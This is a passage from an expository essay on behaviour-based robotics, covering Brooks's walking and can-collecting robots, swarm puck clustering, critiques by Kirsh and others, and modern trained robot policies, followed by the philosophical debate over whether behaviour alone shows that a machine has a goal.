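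| Stage | Machines added | Total | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Holds each leg in a set position |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walks, but takes no account of the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Raises a leg slightly when the load on it is too high |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lifts a leg higher on its next step if something resisted its forward swing |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Lifts the front legs higher when a whisker touches something |
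| Pitch control | 2 | 54 | Stops heavily loaded legs from giving way on a slope |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm is moving nearby |
| Steering | 1 | 57 | Turns towards the movement |

The simple walk begins when a single machine, called Walk, triggers one leg. One of that leg's machines suppresses the signal that normally keeps the leg down, and the leg rises. Another swings the leg forward when it is raised.

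Meanwhile, a single balancing machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and acts to keep the sum at zero. When the raised leg swings forward, the sum becomes positive, and the balancing machine sends every leg a small command to move back. In the raised leg, the forward signal suppresses this command, so only the other five legs move back. If the raised leg swings 20 degrees forward, the others have to move back 4 degrees each to restore the sum to zero. Their feet are on the ground, so this pushes the body forward. The raised leg then comes down, and Walk triggers the next one.

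No machine in this network has an instruction to move the body forward. If somebody held Genghis in the air, its legs would go through the same cycle without moving it forward. Its forward movement is emergent because it depends on the legs, the balancing rule and the floor together.

Walk, however, specifies the order of the steps. Brooks tried two versions of this machine. One lifted three legs at a time, every 1.2 seconds, and the other lifted one leg every 0.4 seconds, working from back to front. Both completed a cycle in 2.4 seconds, and he could change the gait by replacing only Walk. In the paper's summary, Brooks describes the networks as completely decentralised, but in its conclusion he more accurately describes very limited central coordination. Walk and the balancing machine are both central, and Genghis couldn't walk in this way without them.

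Brooks measured the effect of some of the later stages by having Genghis walk over a single obstacle 5 centimetres high and recording its tilt for 12 seconds. With the simple walk, the standard deviation of the front-to-back tilt readings was 3.6. Force balancing reduced it to 2.3, and adding pitch control reduced it to 1.9. The side-to-side figure fell from 0.62 to 0.45 with force balancing and then stayed about the same. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a robot with and without a given layer, and it supports his claim that new layers improved the robot without changing the old ones. The test covered only one obstacle on an otherwise flat surface.

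With all 57 machines running, Genghis could follow a person who walked slowly. The steering machine detected which side had more infrared activity and shortened the backward swing of the legs on that side. The legs on the other side then pushed further, and the robot turned towards the person. This is negative feedback, much like the Moth's steering. The circuits that moved the legs received only a different limit on how far to swing, and no information about the person.

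### Where Brooks put the purpose

Brooks's best-known account of what such a robot contains is *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). Each layer of the robot connects perception to action directly, and the robot is just a collection of these competing behaviours. An observer sees a coherent pattern in what they do together and credits the robot with a central representation or central control. Brooks held that it has neither, that "everything is both central and peripheral," and that no central part holds its purpose.

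Herbert was Brooks's best example of how an observer could go wrong, because it appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither. Braitenberg had given much the same warning, but Brooks was mainly making a point about wiring. An observer would be wrong to think Herbert contains a map, but may be right to say only that it tends to bring cans home. Whether that tendency amounts to a goal is a further question.

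The essay appeared in 1991, but Brooks had completed it in 1987, before Herbert and Genghis were finished. By 1991 his description had changed. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he reported that recent behaviour-based robots had used representations, expectations, plans and goals, though not in the traditional central or symbolic form. His main example was Toto, a robot Maja Matarić had built. Its map was made of active pieces of network. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he complained that critics had wrongly taken him to reject all representation. He wrote that he had rejected the traditional kinds, along with explicit representations of goals within the machine. A page later, he wrote that systems like Toto can have goals.

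These statements are hard to reconcile. When somebody selected a destination for Toto, one place in its map became active, and that activity guided the robot there. The active place represented the goal and helped choose the robot's actions, as Pathplan's angle and distance had in Allen. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* probably offers the best way to reconcile the statements. It argues that Brooks's rejection of central control sets him apart, and that his robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. The first claim fits his robots well, apart from the few central machines in Genghis. The second fits Allen and Toto better than Herbert, which had no stored destination. Brooks tried to show that robots could do without the central decision organs that Wiener had thought necessary.

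### What the designer supplied

Brooks and his students did the planning when they designed the robots. They chose the layers, the order in which to add them, and which would take priority when two conflicted. Each suppressing wire set one of these priorities. In Herbert the connections were actual copper wires, and the priorities never changed while it ran. The designers also chose how strongly obstacles repelled Allen, which turns Herbert took at doorways, and the order in which Genghis lifted its legs. Brooks acknowledged that simple behaviours aren't guaranteed to combine into a useful one, and that getting them to do so takes careful design.

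Brooks also described the aims as the designer's. He listed as a problem for future work how to select behaviours so that a robot would meet "the long term goals that the robot designer has", such as keeping a floor clean. A designer can write down such goals without putting the written statement in the machine. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling did this at SRI International with a robot called Flakey. They used a programming language to describe the goals it should try to satisfy, and a compiler turned the description into a network of logic gates and delays. The stated goals determined the form of the network, but nothing in the running robot had to read or manipulate a statement of them.

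Brooks suggested a similar division of labour for his own robots. A designer who wants a robot to follow a wall can define the task as keeping the readings of three sonars within certain ranges. The designer then has to show that the robot's next action will keep the next readings within those ranges in any surroundings that could have produced the current readings. The designer does all of this reasoning before the robot is switched on, so the robot needs no concept of a wall and no estimate of its own errors.

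The robots took over a small part of this work. Pattie Maes and Brooks programmed Genghis to learn when to move each leg, using a switch on its belly that gave negative feedback when the robot fell. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, it reliably walked by lifting three legs at a time, a pattern that Walk had previously supplied. Much like the relay in Ashby's homeostat, the switch defined failure and left the machine to find a way to avoid it. The programmers wrote the leg behaviours. Brooks reported in 1991 that his laboratory had also tried and failed to produce entirely new behaviours through simulated evolution.

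## How far could robots built this way go?

Brooks's robots mostly did what their designers had worked out in advance. One way to get more from the same simple behaviours is to put several robots in one room, so that each becomes part of the others' surroundings. Walter had already done this on a small scale with his tortoises. Each carried a lamp that went out when its photocell found a light. When two met, each turned towards the other's lamp, which put out its own lamp and left the other with nothing to follow. The two could repeat this for some time, though neither had a circuit for dealing with another tortoise.

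### A heap that no robot is trying to build

If someone scatters dead ants outside a nest, the living ones pick them up, carry them around and drop them. Small clusters form, and eventually nearly all the corpses lie in one or two large ones. An ant needs no plan for this as long as it is more likely to drop a corpse where others already lie. The French biologist P. P. Grassé, who studied nest-building in termites, gave the name *stigmergy* to the general principle that the results of earlier work prompt the next work.

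In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (1994), Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg tried the principle on robots. Each robot was a platform about 20 centimetres long, with two driven wheels and a C-shaped scoop at the front. Two infrared sensors detected walls and other robots but not the small pucks on the floor. A switch closed when the scoop was pushing three or more pucks. Each robot had three behaviours and could run only one at a time.

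- If no sensor was active, it drove straight ahead.
- If it met an obstacle, it turned away through a random angle, keeping any pucks it was pushing.
- If the switch closed, it reversed for one second, which left the pucks behind, and then turned through a random angle.

Avoiding obstacles took priority over dropping pucks. The robots sent each other no messages and had no information about where they were. They couldn't distinguish a group of three pucks from a group of fifty.

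The experimenters laid out 81 pucks in a regular grid in a square arena 2.5 metres wide, and ran three trials with each number of robots from one to five. Within about ten minutes, most of the pucks were in small clusters. Some clusters then grew quickly as others shrank, until two or three large ones remained. The last phase took longest, because the robots mostly knocked a puck or two off a large cluster and often returned them to the same one. Yet the pucks ended up in a single heap, which surprised the experimenters at first.

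The explanation depends on the angle at which a robot hits a cluster. If it hits head-on, the switch closes and the robot leaves behind whatever it was carrying. If it only clips the edge, it may scoop up a puck and carry it away.

| Pucks already in the scoop | What a collision can do to the cluster | How the chance changes as the cluster grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Remove one or two, if the robot clips the edge | Falls slightly |
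| One | Add one, or remove one if the robot clips the edge | Adding becomes more likely, removing slightly less |
| Two | Add two, wherever the robot hits | Rises with the cluster's radius |

Suppose only two clusters remain, of 64 and 16 pucks. The larger has four times as many pucks, so it has about twice the radius and is roughly twice as easy to hit. Robots clip pucks off both at about the same rate. If they remove three from each, about four of the six will end up in the larger cluster and two in the smaller. The larger cluster has then gained a puck and is slightly easier to hit. The process continues until the smaller cluster is gone. After that, a loose puck can only return to the remaining cluster, because nothing else in the arena closes the switch.

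Three robots finished sooner than one or two, but four or five took longer than three. Beckers and colleagues counted how often the robots got in each other's way in 20 minutes. Four robots had just over 100 more encounters than three, and each encounter occupied two robots for about 4 seconds. The fourth robot added 20 minutes of working time, but the extra encounters used up more than 13 of those minutes. Two robots that met beside a cluster could also break it up as they turned away.

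The experimenters could choose where the heap formed by putting a large saucer on the floor. Three robots gathered all the pucks round it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than their average without it. In another trial, the experimenters put down both a saucer and a large plate. When they stopped the trial after 300 minutes, the plate was on top of most of the pucks and the robots were gradually moving the saucer towards it.

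This is a clearer case of interacting reflexes than Walter's tidy floor, because it happened repeatedly and the experimenters could explain it. It also counts as goal-directed behaviour, because the robots keep knocking pucks off the finished heap and bringing them back. No robot has a target size for the heap or a way to detect that it is complete, so they keep working after it is. But the experimenters wanted a single heap and had planned to adjust the robots until they got one.

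### Where larger groups keep the design

Maja Matarić, who had built Toto at MIT, ran a group of about 20 small wheeled robots there in the early 1990s. She gave each robot a few basic behaviours: wandering without collisions, following, spreading out, gathering together and heading home. To make them flock, she had each one add up the turns from several of these behaviours. The group then travelled together with no leader. Only the cohesion was emergent, because each robot already had the direction of home.

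Later builders wanted groups of robots to produce a particular structure, which is harder than making a heap. Dadant's popular summary, *Termite-Inspired Bots Ditch Advance Plans for Local Cues*, describes robots by Justin Werfel and colleagues that build without a centralised plan, taking cues from each other and from what is already there. The robots do work this way, but only after an important step that the summary leaves out. In the system that Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal published in *Science* in 2014, a user first specified the structure, and software then derived rules that guaranteed the robots would build it. The team demonstrated this with three climbing robots. As with SRI's robot Flakey, someone had stated the goal in full before the machines started.

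In the same year, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Nagpal had 1,024 coin-sized robots shuffle into shapes such as a star, which took about twelve hours. Again there was no leader, but every robot carried a copy of the shape. The number of robots had grown about two hundredfold since the puck experiments, and the outcome was much more exact, but the designers got this precision by putting a description of the result into the rules or into every robot. A heap needs no such description because almost any rule that favours larger clusters will produce one.

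### Kirsh's tea tray

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) was a reply to Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation*, published in the same journal that year. Kirsh took Brooks to believe that 97 per cent of human activity could do without concepts, and asked whether this was true. He preferred the word "concept" to "representation" because Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with things in the world, which on some definitions already counts as representing them. To have a concept in Kirsh's sense, a creature must be able to recognise a property that several things share and consider whether other things have it too. Someone with the concept of red, for example, understands that both apples and paint can be red.

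Kirsh conceded that robots built this way could do a good deal. A player can solve a jigsaw puzzle mainly by looking, even though it seems to require careful thought. The shape of a gap determines which piece fits, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player doesn't need to plan ahead. Kirsh called such activities *situation-determined*. They require enough cues that the creature can sense, and a world in which a wrong move rarely leads into a trap.

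He then listed activities that don't meet these conditions:

- dealing with other agents whose behaviour one must predict;
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses;
- using a recipe or advice, which describes a situation from nobody's point of view in particular;
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
- creative activities that no present stimulus controls, such as much of conversation.

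A robot making tea for guests could use simple control loops to pour and stir. But it would also have to work out how many cups and biscuits the guests need, and arrange everything on a tray so that nothing tips over on the way to the parlour. Where the first cup should go depends on what else has to fit on the tray.

Kirsh thought that learning and choosing would cause trouble as well. A robot that recognises a drinks can by a streak of red and a shiny circle can't use that skill to pick up a coffee cup. Someone has to build a new layer for each object, unless the robot can represent what cans and cups have in common. To choose between eating and drinking, a robot might store its hunger and thirst as two charges and act on whichever is greater. That works in front of an open refrigerator, but it doesn't explain why a hungry person might turn down a poor breakfast for a voucher for a five-course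 lunch.

The puck robots work among other agents without predicting them, so working among others doesn't always require an inner model, though Kirsh claimed only that it often does. He also admitted that, without measurements of how fast a creature can use its memory, he and Brooks were arguing from intuition. Much of his case is that it is hard to see how a machine could do something without concepts, which is a weak basis for saying that no machine could. The tea tray argument is stronger, because the robot needs specific information that it can't get by looking at its immediate surroundings.

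### What Brooks could answer

Brooks replied to critics of this kind in 1991. He said that he was not exaggerating for effect, and that he did not privately expect to need a conventional reasoning system as well. He thought that his approach could cover all of intelligence, including human intelligence, and that thought would emerge as robots and their surroundings became more complex. He acknowledged that nobody could yet show that it would scale up, but pointed out that the same was true of symbolic AI. As evidence of a trend, he cited his walking robots Genghis, which had 12 motors and 20 sensors, and its successor, which had 23 motors and more than 150 sensors.

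That evidence shows the method could cope with a more complicated body. It doesn't address Kirsh's examples, since a robot with 150 sensors still can't sense how many guests are coming. Brooks had a stronger argument about test conditions. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he complained that programmers gave conventional AI systems neat descriptions of the world, whereas his robots had to find everything out through unreliable sensors. The conventional systems could therefore seem more capable without being any closer to working in a real kitchen.

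Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote at MIT, was a partial answer to Kirsh. It played a video game in which many opponents launch projectiles at the player's character. Its only memory was six markers that it could place on things in the game, such as the nearest opponent, whereas a conventional program might have named each opponent and kept a record of it. A network of logic gates chose each move based on what the markers were tracking. Pengi could also predict what would happen if it launched a projectile itself. So a machine can look a short way ahead without a full model, as long as everything it needs is on the screen.

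Pattie Maes had worked with Brooks, but her *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence* (1993) was probably the fairest assessment at the time. She wrote that neither conventional nor behaviour-based AI had had much success with the problems the other studied. Conventional AI had produced systems with deep knowledge of one subject, while behaviour-based AI had produced machines that could do several simple things in changing surroundings.

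Five years later, the main difficulty remained. Keijzer (1998), in *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, was sympathetic to Brooks but held that the existing robots worked only where their surroundings supplied enough context. He thought the real test was anticipatory behaviour, meaning behaviour organised over a long time when the immediate surroundings give too little guidance. One of his examples was the migration of the knot, a wading bird that breeds in the Arctic and spends the rest of the year on distant coasts. A task isn't anticipatory just because it takes a long time. Herbert was slow to bring a can home, but at each doorway its compass and the can between its fingers were enough to determine the next turn. Keijzer hoped to explain the harder cases by studying how processes on different scales of time and space interact, as they do when an embryo develops, but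 he had only an outline of a theory and no robot that could migrate.

### Choosing between behaviours

Even a robot that doesn't need to plan may have several things to do at once. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, begins with a zebra that is short of both food and water and can see a predator nearby. It could graze, walk to a water hole or stand still, but it can't do all three, and choosing among them is the *action selection problem*. Brooks usually solved it by fixing priorities in advance. This is reasonable for a robot that must always stop before hitting a wall, but less suitable for eating and drinking, because neither should always come first.

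Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, describes a distributed network of behaviours whose priorities can change from moment to moment. Each behaviour has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, and a list of conditions it is likely to bring about or destroy. Each also has a level of activation, which comes from two main sources. The present situation adds activation to behaviours whose required conditions already hold, and goals add activation to behaviours that would achieve them.

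The behaviours then pass activation to one another. Suppose an animal is thirsty and can see a distant pond. The goal of relieving thirst activates drinking, but the animal can't drink yet because it isn't at the water. Drinking therefore passes activation to walking towards water, which would get the animal there. The animal starts walking once that behaviour's activation reaches a threshold and exceeds that of any other available behaviour. When it arrives, drinking becomes available too. Behaviours also reduce the activation of others that would undo the conditions they need. If no available behaviour reaches the threshold, the threshold falls until one does.

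No part of the network stores the sequence "walk, then drink", but the goal is explicit and helps determine which behaviour runs. Maes wrote that in behaviour-based systems it was acceptable for goals or planning to be properties that one can observe but can't trace to a particular internal structure. In her own network, that was true of the planning but not of the goals.

Tyrrell tested this network against other methods in a detailed simulation. The animal had to find water and three kinds of nutrient, escape predators on the ground and in the air, avoid cliffs and herds, groom itself, get home to sleep, and find mates. It was blind at night, and by day it usually misperceived anything that wasn't right next to it. Its score was the number of times it mated in its life, which depended heavily on staying alive. Tyrrell also varied the animal's vision, memory and control of movement to check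 that the results didn't depend on one set of details.

According to Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Tyrrell compared five methods. Two came from the study of animals: drive theory, and Konrad Lorenz's model in which motivation builds up like water in a tank. The others were Maes's network, a robot control system by Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton, and Tyrrell's own extension of that system. Tyrrell's extension did best, and he considered it nearly optimal. Maes's network did particularly badly. In *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994), Tyrrell concluded that central parts of its design made it unsuitable for the kinds of choices an animal makes.

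One of its faults, Bryson notes, was that it failed to favour actions that satisfy a need over actions that only lead towards satisfying one. An animal standing in a pond should usually drink before it sets off to look for something else. Tyrrell's own method explicitly penalised preparatory actions, as well as rewards that were distant or uncertain.

The winning method also postponed its decision until the last moment. In one of Tyrrell's illustrations, there is good food to the west, with a value of 0.8, and poorer food and some water to the east, each with a value of 0.6. A method that first decides to deal with hunger, and then looks for the best food, will go west. If every need can contribute to the score of every direction, east may win because one journey serves two needs. Simple addition would give east 1.2 and west 0.8, although Tyrrell found that another rule for combining the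 inputs worked better.

This seemed to favour systems in which everything runs in parallel, as Brooks had recommended. But Bryson then beat Tyrrell's method in his own simulation with a system that usually ignored most of what was going on. Her program checked a short list of urgent needs at every step. Otherwise it kept to one part of a prepared hierarchy of actions, such as looking for a mate, until that part succeeded, failed or gave way to something more urgent. She argued that it was worth losing some compromises to make the controller much simpler to design.

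These results may not apply to Brooks's work, because Tyrrell didn't test the subsumption architecture, which he thought Brooks had defined too loosely, and the simulation gave the animal much of the perception and navigation that a real robot has to do for itself. Still, the results count against the hope that a good order of actions would arise just from simple modules interacting. The two best methods both had a carefully designed hierarchy. They also had internal quantities for hunger, dirt, distance from home and so on. As a result, much of the animal's behaviour consisted of reducing several errors that competed for control of its legs.

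### Maps, planners and a vacuum cleaner

Toto was the best answer from Brooks's side to the criticism that his robots couldn't act on anything out of sight. It wandered through offices, following walls and furniture, while another layer of its control system detected landmarks such as a clear wall or a corridor. When it found a new landmark, an unused piece of network came to represent that place and formed links to the pieces representing neighbouring places. Toto recognised a place it had visited before by comparing the landmark with what the active piece of network had predicted, and by using a compass and a rough estimate of its position.

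When someone picked a destination, the corresponding piece of network sent out a signal that spread from place to place along the links, adding up the distance as it went. If the signal reached Toto's location by two routes, one 8 metres long and the other 13, the robot would set off along the shorter one. At the next landmark, another piece of network became active, and the signal arriving there determined the next direction. Toto didn't need to store a complete route, so if it strayed to another known place, it could continue from there. If two destinations were active, it went to the nearer one.

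So Toto could respond to places beyond its senses, one of the abilities on Kirsh's list. It needed no separate planning program, since the same pieces of network stored the map and worked out the route. But the map only helped it find its way, and it still didn't have concepts in Kirsh's sense. The piece of network for a corridor could be active or inactive and could pass on a signal, but Toto couldn't combine it with anything else to represent, for example, that the corridor would be crowded at noon.

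Other researchers put a planner on top of a behaviour-based system. Chris Malcolm and Tim Smithers at Edinburgh built a system in which a conventional AI program planned how to assemble an object, and a behaviour-based system carried out each step with a robot arm. Brooks explained that if the lower system can reliably fit parts together despite small errors, the planner can ignore those errors, which makes its problem much easier. Around 1990, several groups adopted similar two-level designs, in which the planner made slow decisions about what to do and the reactive system handled anything that needed an immediate response.

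Brooks kept to his purer approach and became more ambitious. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) described a humanoid robot and named four themes they thought essential to human intelligence: development, social interaction, embodiment and the integration of many abilities. They were proposing a way to study intelligence, and building a robot on those themes falls far short of showing that the themes are sufficient.

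The approach had its greatest practical success with a much humbler machine, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. iRobot, a company that Brooks had co-founded, began to sell it in 2002. The early models had no map. They spiralled outwards, followed walls and turned away from whatever they hit, which covered most of a floor in about half an hour. These simple reflexes were enough to make a useful product, and iRobot sold millions of Roombas. In 2015 the company brought out a model that used a camera to build a map. This model wasted less effort because it could clean in orderly rows and, after recharging, resume where it had left off.

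### Robots trained from examples

Engineers now train most of the behaviours of the most capable robots instead of writing them by hand. They train a *control policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. Much of the training data comes from people guiding a robot through a task. Many recent policies also accept a written instruction, so one network can carry out many tasks.

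Builders often put a slower model above the policy. In February 2025, the company Figure described a humanoid with two linked networks. The larger one interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and the smaller one adjusted the robot's movements 200 times a second. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, paired a model that plans the steps of a task with one that performs them. Both resemble the two-level hybrids of 1990, but training has replaced most of the hand-written parts.

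Mercedes-Benz and BMW have tried humanoid robots in their car plants. Researchers have also used language models to choose a robot's next step from the skills it already has. That would have surprised both sides in 1991, since nobody designed those models specifically to control robots.

Brooks remains sceptical about humanoids. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands well mainly by watching videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they detect. Brooks has long argued that a machine needs the right sensors in contact with the world and that a description of the world can't replace them, and here he applies this argument about embodiment to training data. Factory trials don't show whether he is right, because a robot can move many car parts without the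 fine control he meant, such as handling small objects by feel.

Brooks's central engineering point has held up well. A robot still needs a fast loop from sensors to motors that keeps working while slower processes select its actions, and current designs have one. Few builders now try to give a robot a complete symbolic description of a room before it moves. Engineers also accept that they have to show that a robot works in ordinary surroundings, although they now do far more training in simulation than he would have liked.

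His claim that the same method could cover everything has held up much less well. Kirsh's tea tray task required counting the guests, taking advice and thinking about cups that weren't yet in view, and builders now add a language model to provide those abilities. Kirsh was also partly right about the can and the coffee cup. Trained policies transfer from one object to another because the network forms internal representations of what the objects have in common, though these aren't the hand-written symbols that conventional AI researchers had expected. Builders have also dropped the ban on explicit goals, since a robot that follows written instructions is told its goal each time someone gives it a job. Whether training also leaves goals in the network that nobody stated is a separate question.

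## Does behaviour alone show that a machine has a goal?

Brooks's robot Herbert tended to bring soda cans home, and a thermostat tends to keep its strip at the temperature set on the dial. People who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether either machine has a goal. Some think that having a goal is just behaving in this way. Others think the behaviour is only evidence of a goal, and that this evidence can be misleading.

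Psychologists had this disagreement before cybernetics existed. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces it through American behaviourism, which studied the mind through observable behaviour. Edward Tolman at first identified an animal's purpose with its behaviour. His student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that Tolman was inferring the purpose from the behaviour. By 1928 Tolman had conceded this, but he maintained that the inference was objective.

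The 1943 paper on purpose reopened the argument. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised it in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, and Taylor wrote a rejoinder.

### The car and the compass

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that even a still object then "behaves" if the things around it move, as a parked car does when a lorry drives past. This is true, but it does little to weaken the 1943 paper's account of purpose, which counted only active behaviour as purposeful. The parked car's behaviour is not active, because the car supplies no energy.

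The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Taylor noted that the paper never defines "correlation", and took the word in its ordinary sense of any mutual relation. On that reading, almost anything that comes to a stop has reached a goal. If a clock's spring happens to run down just as a church bell strikes twelve, the clock has used its own energy to reach a definite relation in time to the bell. Yet the paper gives a clock as an example of something with no purpose.

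The paper also required only that the behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. If this means that somebody could interpret it that way, the requirement excludes nothing. If it means that somebody could reasonably do so, the paper needs to explain what makes an interpretation reasonable. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the phrase was vague but gave no such explanation.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with their example of a car that chases a man along a road, steered either by a driver or by sensors and controls. They held that a purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", as Nahas quotes them, without speculation about the structure of whatever performs it.

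The example shows that one account of the steering can cover both cars. But the passage, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, starts from the premise that the car has a "clear purpose", so it can't show how to recognise one. If the driver hadn't noticed the man and was going home by the same road, the car would move in the same way until the man turned off. It would also move in the same way if the driver only wanted to frighten him, until the driver braked at the last moment. An observer can't distinguish these cases until the movements diverge. The reply makes most sense as a claim about what the car *would* do in a range of circumstances, which is much more than anyone can see in one chase.

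Nahas notes that in their reply Rosenblueth and Wiener also revised their classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their example of purposelessness. The weighted one presumably qualified because it tends to stop in the same place. But if a compass needle has a purpose because it swings back to north, it is hard to see why a pendulum doesn't have one too. The requirement they gave up, that an object supply its own energy, had been useful because it excluded such cases.

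In the rejoinder, Taylor granted that they had clarified their position and accepted their complaint that he hadn't given his own. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires some future state, believes the behaviour will help bring it about, and acts accordingly. The belief and the desire needn't be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

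Taylor makes his best point in a footnote, where he says that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. Someone who walks into the kitchen for a glass knows what they are after before reaching the cupboard. If the purpose were just a pattern in the movements, the walker would have to infer it as an onlooker does. This counts heavily against identifying purpose with outward behaviour, but it doesn't settle how good behaviour is as evidence of purpose. Taylor's appeal to unconscious beliefs also weakens his position. The only sign that the man believed in the chair is that he sat on it, and a critic could say on similar grounds that a thermostat believes the room is cold.

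Taylor also noticed that the dispute was more than thirty years old. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry agreed that such devices respond to a disturbance in a way that cancels it. But he thought it was meaningless to add that they do so *in order to* cancel it.

### Goals that don't exist, and goals that come in bundles

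The 1943 definition ties a goal to some other object or event, and its account of feedback describes signals coming from the goal. But people and animals often pursue things that aren't there. Nahas quotes Perry's 1918 example of someone hunting for a pin, who isn't responding to any particular pin and can keep hunting even if there is none to find. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, even though the stream has dried up. A missing pin sends out no signals, so having a goal can't consist in receiving signals from it.

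Someone who defines goals by behaviour can answer that the hunter is looking for a pin if finding one *would* end the hunt. By the same test, Walter's tortoise, which drives in loops until its photocell detects a light, is searching for a light even in a house where every lamp is off. The test works less well for impossible goals. People tried for centuries to square the circle with ruler and compasses, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. No correct construction could have ended their search, though a mistaken one might have. Their goal is much easier to identify from what they had in mind than from what would have stopped them.

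Taylor also argued that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. When Wiener's cart, the Moth, approaches a lamp on an ordinary run, it reaches the lamp, gets warm, and receives equal light on its two photocells, and any of these might be its goal.

Experiments can help distinguish between a machine's possible goals. If someone sets out two equally bright lamps, the cart should head for the gap between them, which is evidence that its goal isn't to reach a lamp. If someone swaps the lamp for one that gives off almost no heat, the cart still approaches, which is evidence that it isn't seeking warmth. Okasha discusses a similar example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down in the water during the day. Tests with artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them fairly constant,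 though they probably benefit from something that normally goes with the light level, such as avoiding predators. Taylor therefore overstated the problem, because an experimenter can often find out which quantity a system is tracking without consulting anyone's wishes.

Some candidate goals can't be separated in this way. At a given dial setting, a mechanical thermostat keeps its strip both at 65°F and bent just far enough to touch the contact. Nothing that happens in the room can bring about one without the other. Okasha makes the related point that when a behaviour has one effect that causes another, which effect we call "the" goal is partly a matter of convention.

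### Persistence and plasticity

Three philosophical works tried to make the behavioural test exact: Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Ernest Nagel's mature account (1977).

- **Persistence** means that the system keeps heading for the goal when something disturbs it, because it makes changes that compensate.
- **Plasticity** means that the system can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes.

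Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the proportion is close to 90 per cent again. A simpler case of plasticity comes from Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley, where rats swam through a flooded maze to the food.

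Braithwaite defined plasticity as something one could in principle count. He used *variancy* for the set of all circumstances in which a system, starting from its present state, would reach the goal. The behaviour is plastic if this set has more than one member. A torpedo with a locked rudder hits a ship only if the ship crosses one particular line at the right moment, while a homing torpedo can hit ships over a wide area. He added that explaining behaviour by its goal is useful when we have learned the variancy from experience and could not have worked it out from the mechanism.

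Sommerhoff's version required the action to match the circumstances, and required that it would have changed to match them if they had been different. A gun that tracks an aircraft meets this requirement, because its barrel would have pointed elsewhere if the aircraft had flown elsewhere, but a fixed gun that happens to hit an aircraft does not. The requirement also excludes the clock that stopped as the bell struck twelve, because the clock would have stopped at the same moment even if the bell had rung ten minutes late.

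A marble in a bowl is a harder case. It ends up at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released, whether it rolls straight down or spirals, and it comes back if flicked. It is therefore both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau quotes Nagel's admission that, without some further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

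Nagel's further condition was that the variables controlling the system must be independent. This means that any value of one must be compatible, at the same moment, with any value of the others. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force that returns the marble is approximately

$$F = -\frac{mg}{R}\,x$$

where $m$ is the marble's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $R$ is the radius of the bowl's curve and $x$ is the marble's distance from the centre. Once $x$ has a value, $F$ can have only one. Nagel contrasted this with James Watt's governor, in which weighted arms spread out as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms. The two depend on each other only because someone has connected them.

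It isn't obvious which variables have to be independent. Bedau tested five possibilities and found a counterexample to each.

| What has to be independent | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that affect the system | It admits a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
| Two restoring forces | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back |
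| Two restoring forces, which must also be coordinated | It excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood |
| The disturbing force and the restoring force | It excludes most genuine cases, because a working system makes the two balance |
| The same two forces, apart from any balance that the system itself produces | It admits the marble again |

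The last version is the closest to what Nagel meant by the governor. Bedau replies that a bowl can be taken apart too. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, a push on the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back. So the marble's return depended on the bowl's structure, just as the engine's steady speed depended on the governor. This seems right, because the laws of nature don't guarantee that there is a bowl.

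Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up their 1943 requirement that a thing supply the energy for its own behaviour. That requirement would work better here, because it excludes a marble that moves only with the energy of a flick but includes a steam engine, which draws on its boiler. It would also admit some odd cases, such as a candle flame, which burns its own wax and recovers its shape after a draught.

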